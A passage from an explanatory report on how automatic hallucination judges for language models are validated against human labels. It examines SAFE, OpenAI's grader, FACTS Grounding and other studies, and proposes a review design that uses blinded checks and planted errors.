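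Adding 62 errors to 1,000 claims also raises the error rate from 2% to nearly 8%, which may make labellers more alert than in ordinary work. Spreading the planted errors over several larger batches reduces this effect. The labellers should know that some items are tests, but not which ones. The developer has to remove the test items before calculating the natural error rate.

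## How judges in actual use have been validated

Most published checks on the judges that researchers and AI companies use are simpler than this. People label some of the cases the judge has seen, and the researchers report how often those labels match the judge's verdicts. Sometimes they also review the mismatches to see which verdict was right.

### SAFE and its 100 disagreements

SAFE, the judge that reads search-engine snippets, comes from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) by Jerry Wei and colleagues. To validate it, they reused about 16,000 facts from biographies written by language models. Crowd workers had labelled these facts for an earlier benchmark, FActScore. SAFE gave the same label as the workers for 72% of them. Wei and colleagues then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements themselves, with the whole web to search. They sided with SAFE in 76 cases,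 with the workers in 19, and with neither in five.

Errors were common in these biographies. In the ones ChatGPT wrote, only 58% of the facts counted as supported, so a judge that called every fact supported would have agreed with the workers nearly 60% of the time. The full set contains thousands of errors, so the sample of errors is large enough. It is unclear whether SAFE would do as well on a current model, which makes fewer errors and probably subtler ones.

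The review also used a different standard from the original labels. The crowd workers judged the facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE and the reviewers could use any website. If a fact is true but missing from Wikipedia, a careful worker would mark it unsupported, SAFE would accept it, and the reviewers would count the worker as wrong. Some of SAFE's 76 wins may be cases like this.

### OpenAI's grader for GPT-5

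OpenAI validated the grader it used on responses to prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. The grader extracted claims from each response, people independently judged whether those claims were correct, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. OpenAI does not report how many claims the people checked, how many of those contained errors, or who the people were.

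Without those counts, readers can infer very little from 75% agreement. If the labellers marked 100 of 1,000 claims as errors, a grader that catches 90 of them and flags 240 other claims agrees with the labellers on 75% of the claims, but so does one that catches none and flags 150 others. The inspection of disagreements rules out the second grader but still leaves a wide range for how well the grader might detect errors.

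The 75% agreement is also hard to reconcile with the error rates that OpenAI published. To disagree on 25% of the claims, the grader and the labellers would have had to flag at least 25% between them, even if they never flagged the same claim. In the published comparison, the grader flagged at most 12.9% of any model's claims. At that rate, the labellers would have had to flag at least 12.1% of the claims in the validation set, or 25% if they had confirmed half of the grader's flags. The validation set may therefore have contained more errors than the responses OpenAI reported on, or the labellers may have marked many correct claims as errors.

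In OpenAI's check, people saw only the claims that the grader had extracted, so they couldn't notice a false statement that it had skipped. Agreement on whether a claim is correct also doesn't show that the grader can distinguish major errors from minor ones, which the response-level rates depend on. For the public prompt sets, OpenAI used the two-step o3 judge described earlier. It published that judge's prompts but mentions no comparison with human labels in the same section.

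### Later system cards

In the hallucination section of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI uses conversations users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It reports whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the error the user flagged. The section has no agreement figure and no count of human labels.

The second measure is probably more reliable, because checking whether a response repeats a known error is much easier than searching it for unknown ones. OpenAI could also test the grader on these conversations by having experts confirm the errors that users reported, then measuring the share of confirmed errors that the grader finds in the original responses. That share would be the grader's sensitivity to errors that users notice, but a poor guide to its sensitivity to subtle ones.

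The 75% figure from August 2025 can't replace a newer check. In the card's discussion of safety tests, OpenAI warns that graders, datasets and policies change over time, which makes scores from different cards hard to compare. A grader needs new validation when it changes or when it is applied to a model that makes different errors.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 summarises results on closed-book factual questions, which the model answers without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net accuracy was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. If each question has a short known answer, the grader mostly has to compare two short texts, and wrong answers are common enough that a modest number of labels can validate it. Validating the grader on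 this task wouldn't show that it works on long responses.

Different kinds of hallucination can need different graders too. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the card for Claude Mythos Preview treats factual hallucinations separately from input hallucinations, such as describing an attachment that the user never sent. A grader can detect a missing attachment from the conversation alone.

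### The judges behind two benchmarks

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests whether long responses stay within a supplied document. Alon Jacovi and colleagues tried several prompts on a held-out set and kept the best one for each judge (*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). The final score averages the verdicts of three judge models from different companies, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because a judge may favour responses from its own family of models.

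Averaging reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. If each judge scores its own family three points too high, a Gemini, GPT or Claude model still gains one point over a model from any other company. Averaging doesn't improve sensitivity either, because the sensitivity of the average is the average of the three judges' sensitivities. An error that all three miss has no effect on the score. Choosing the best of several prompts is sensible, but the chosen prompt's score on the set used to choose it will tend to be slightly too high, because the choice depends partly on luck.

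HalluHard's human check, described earlier, covered a little over 120 claims. At the rates of unsupported content that Fan and colleagues found on research questions, about 35 to 100 of these would be errors. That would be enough to measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 8 to 13 points if the errors were independent, but the true margin is wider because the claims come from only ten responses. A check of this size is still informative for HalluHard because models fail on it so often. The same number of claims from a model with a 1% error rate would contain about one error, too few to estimate sensitivity.

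### A judge that sees the answer key

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested whether language models notice that a programming request can't be met, for example because it names a software package that doesn't exist. They wrote 270 impossible requests and 91 similar ones that can be met, and collected 6,137 responses from 17 models. They gave the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, the request, the response and a short memo explaining why the request was impossible. The judge labelled each response a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer.

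One of the researchers labelled 138 responses, 45 of them as hallucinations. The judge flagged 42 of these (93%, 95% interval 82–98%) and five of the other 93. Across all three labels, it agreed with the researcher on 94% of responses, with a kappa of 0.91.

The researcher first labelled the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, then reviewed and settled every disagreement. The 94% is the judge's agreement with the settled labels. Because the researcher didn't revisit the cases where they and the judge had agreed, the review could raise this figure but not lower it.

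The memo makes the judge's task easier than ordinary fact-checking, but it can also mislead the judge. When a response was empty because the model had reached its word limit while reasoning, the judge often called it a refusal, apparently because the memo described the request as impossible. Dasu and colleagues added a fixed rule for these 33 responses. The judge also missed three hallucinations in the labelled set, all of which it had called refusals.

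The judge's errors have little effect on the main result. It flagged hallucinations on 54% of the impossible requests, and correcting for its measured sensitivity and specificity changes that figure to about 55%. The rate on the requests that could be met is much less certain. The judge flagged 70 of the 1,547 responses to those requests, or 4.5%. In the labelled set, it flagged five of the 52 responses that the researcher had called correct, or 10%, with an interval of 4% to 21%. If those five flags were false alarms, all 70 could be false alarms too.

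Judges in actual use may not have been validated. Dasu and colleagues say that most disagreements involved answers to these possible requests that used a real package but invented part of its interface. An invented interface fits their own definition of a hallucination, so the judge may have been right and the labels wrong. Whichever was wrong, 138 labels are enough to support the 54% figure but not the 4.5% figure.

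### From short answers to long ones

Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, used GPT-5 mini to label the responses on which they trained and tested a small hallucination detector. To check these labels, they ran GPT-5 mini on 2,000 answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions with human-labelled right and wrong answers. Whenever GPT-5 mini labelled an answer as wrong, they ran it again without the reference answer, and they discarded the 147 answers that it then labelled as correct.

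That left 1,853 answers, 873 of them wrong. GPT-5 mini caught 869 of the wrong answers and also flagged 83 of the 980 correct ones, for an agreement of 95.3%. Because nearly half of the answers were wrong, the sample measures both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate precisely. Keeping the discarded answers with their first verdicts would have lowered the agreement. If all 147 had been correct answers, agreement would have been 88% and the false-alarm rate 20% instead of 8.5%. Discarding them is reasonable for training data, but a judge in ordinary use has to give a verdict on every answer.

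Fujikawa and Sato then used the same judge, GPT-5 mini, on LongFact, whose prompts ask for long answers and have no reference answers. The judge had no web search and relied only on information from its training. Fujikawa and Sato state that the TruthfulQA result doesn't establish how accurate the LongFact labels are.

Their own figures suggest that the judge behaved quite differently on LongFact. With a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, it would have flagged about 83 of 981 long answers by Llama 3.3 70B even if every one had been correct, but it flagged only 35. The false-alarm rate must therefore have been lower there, and the judge may also have been worse at catching errors.

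The effect of length suggests the same conclusion. The judge found errors in 14.8% of answers when they averaged about 240 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but in only 3.6% when they averaged nearly 980. The share should have risen with length. Fujikawa and Sato suggest that the longer prompt may have changed which facts the models stated. A judge that overlooks more errors in longer texts would produce the same pattern, and only human labels on the long answers could distinguish the two explanations.

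### Expert labels at a realistic error rate

In one labelled set of clinical summaries, errors are as rare as in ordinary output. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Elham Asgari and colleagues had clinicians label 12,999 sentences from medical notes written by 18 versions of a language-model system. The clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, or about 191.

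Asgari and colleagues collected their labels to measure the models' errors, but the labels could also be used to validate a judge. With 191 errors, an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, or somewhat more if errors in the same note are related. A judge with that sensitivity and a specificity of 95% would correctly flag about 153 errors and wrongly flag about 640 good sentences. A judge that passed every sentence would agree with the clinicians 98.5% of the time.

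| Labelled set | Items | Errors | Labelled by | Agreement with judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | about 16,000 facts | thousands | crowd workers | 72% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 grader | not given | not given | not given | 75% |
| Dasu and colleagues | 138 responses | 45 | one researcher | 94% |
| Fujikawa and Sato | 1,853 answers | 873 | TruthfulQA's labellers | 95% |
| Clinical notes | 12,999 sentences | about 191 | clinicians | no judge tested |

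The two highest agreement figures come from sets where a third to a half of the items contain errors. Only the clinical set has an error rate close to that of a good current model.

Some organisations avoid the problem by having experts do all the judging. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact annotated chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. They found mistakes such as outdated figures presented as current and rules for one part of the UK presented as UK-wide. An automatic judge could easily miss these, because a web search may turn up an old page or a page about one nation that supports the claim, so answers like these would be useful for testing a judge.

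### Does winning the disagreements validate a judge?

OpenAI wrote that inspecting disagreements gave it confidence in the grader, and Wei and colleagues concluded that SAFE outperforms crowd workers because it was right more often when the two disagreed. This reasoning is sound for comparing a judge with a group of labellers. When both give a claim the same verdict, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the disagreements. SAFE and the workers disagreed on 28% of the facts. In the disagreements examined, SAFE was right 76% of the time and the workers 19%, so SAFE was more accurate by 28% × (76% − 19%), or about 16 percentage points.

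The review doesn't show how accurate SAFE is, because nobody checked the 72% of facts on which SAFE and the workers agreed. The next table shows how accurate each would be under different assumptions about those facts.

| Agreed verdicts that are right | SAFE's accuracy | Workers' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 93% | 77% |
| 90% | 86% | 70% |
| 80% | 79% | 63% |

SAFE is correct in the same 76 disagreements in every row. Reviewing more disagreements would narrow the interval around the 76% (currently 67% to 83%) but wouldn't help to choose between the rows.

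When errors are rare, a judge can be right in most of its disagreements with human labellers without finding a single error. In the table's example, 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong. The labellers catch 13 of them and also mark 30 correct claims as wrong. The table compares the example judge, which catches 16 errors and raises 49 false alarms, with a judge that passes every claim. It assumes that the labellers also caught 12 of those 16 errors and raised two of the same false alarms.

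| | Example judge | Pass everything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreements with labellers | 80 | 43 |
| Disagreements the judge wins | 32 (40%) | 30 (70%) |
| Errors found | 16 | 0 |

Nearly all of these disagreements are about correct claims, so the result depends mainly on who raises fewer false alarms. A reviewer should therefore count wins separately for correct and incorrect claims.

OpenAI's finding is stronger than a count of wins because it compares how many errors the judge and the labellers found. If reviewers confirm 60 errors among the judge's flags and 40 among the labellers', the judge's sensitivity is 1.5 times theirs, however many errors both missed. But the two sensitivities could be 90% and 60%, or 45% and 30%. Developers who use the judge to estimate a model's error rate need to know which pair is closer to the truth.

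The reviewers may also be biased towards the judge. A language model usually gives a fluent reason for its verdict, while a crowd worker often leaves only a label. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a model's suggestions chose its labels about twice as often as people who didn't. Explanations may have had a similar effect on Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers, who often sided with the models. The models may well have been right, but this kind of review can't show how many of the changes came from better evidence rather than persuasive writing.

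### When people are the weaker party

One defense of these validations, supported by good evidence, is that agreement with people is the wrong target when people are worse at the task than the judge. Crowd workers passed nearly every faulty summary in StorySumm. When GPT-4 flagged news summaries that human labels had marked as correct, it was right about four times out of five. A developer who insists on high agreement with such labels will reject judges for finding real errors.

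SAFE was more accurate than crowd workers who could consult only Wikipedia, but that doesn't show it is more accurate than a specialist with a day to spend on the question. Even if a judge outperformed every available person, we still wouldn't know how many errors it misses.

People can still check a judge that finds errors better than they do, because confirming an error is easier than noticing it. Once the judge has flagged a sentence and cited the passage that appears to contradict it, an ordinary labeller can usually decide whether the flag is correct, so human review of flags is fairly trustworthy. For claims that the judge passed, reviewers still have to search for errors unaided.

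Some tests don't depend on human readers. Dasu and colleagues could check a registry to see whether a package existed, so they could be certain when one didn't, even if every reader would have believed it did. Planted errors provide the same certainty for claims about other subjects.

### A review that includes the claims a judge passes

One published check already has two features of a better design. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, validated a judge by sampling 100 answers it had flagged and 100 it had passed. One person labelled all 200 from the question, the evidence and the answer, without seeing the judge's verdict, and found 80 hallucinations among the flagged answers and seven among the passed ones.

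Agreement was 86.5%, and the judge caught 80 of the 87 hallucinations in the sample (92%). The 92% needs reweighting because the judge flagged about two thirds of the answers in the full dataset but half of those in the sample. The correction would be much larger for an accurate model. If a judge passed 95% of answers and 7% of those contained errors, it would catch only 38% of all errors, but the unweighted figure would still be 92%.

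A developer could extend this design to deal with persuasive explanations and with weak reviewers:

1. Run the judge on a random sample of ordinary claims.
2. Give reviewers all the flagged claims and a random share of the passed ones, mixed together, with the judge's verdicts hidden.
3. Have the reviewers check each claim against the sources, with plenty of time, and record a verdict.
4. Then show them a one-sentence description of a possible error in each claim, without saying who wrote it. For flagged claims, the description comes from the judge. For passed claims, it comes from an unrelated model, with some deliberately false descriptions added.
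5. Have the reviewers record a second verdict and quote the passage that supports it.

The judge can't influence the first verdict, and the second lets reviewers confirm errors they couldn't have found alone. The false descriptions measure how easily reviewers are swayed.

Suppose 5,000 claims contain 100 errors, and a judge catches 60 of them and raises 245 false alarms. Under this design, the reviewers check all 305 flagged claims and 1,000 of the 4,695 passed ones, which on average contain eight or nine of the 40 missed errors. The estimated sensitivity is 60%, with an interval from about 44% to 74%. If ordinary labellers had checked all 5,000 claims and reviewers had checked only those where the labellers and the judge disagreed, the labellers and the judge might together have found 72 of the errors, and the judge's sensitivity would have seemed to be 83% (60 of 72).

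The result depends on how well reviewers check both the flagged and the passed claims. If they accept one in ten false complaints, they will confirm about 25 of the judge's false alarms as errors, which raises its apparent sensitivity to 68%. If they find only 70% of the errors among the passed claims, they will underestimate how many errors the judge misses. Planting known errors among the passed claims would show what share the reviewers miss and allow a correction.

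The design requires about 1,300 careful reviews, or roughly 110 hours at the pace of HalluHard's students. If ordinary labellers first checked all 5,000 claims, the reviewers could also look at the claims those labellers flagged, but this would narrow the interval only slightly, to about 45% to 71%. The developer would do better to spend the extra hours reviewing more of the claims the judge passed.
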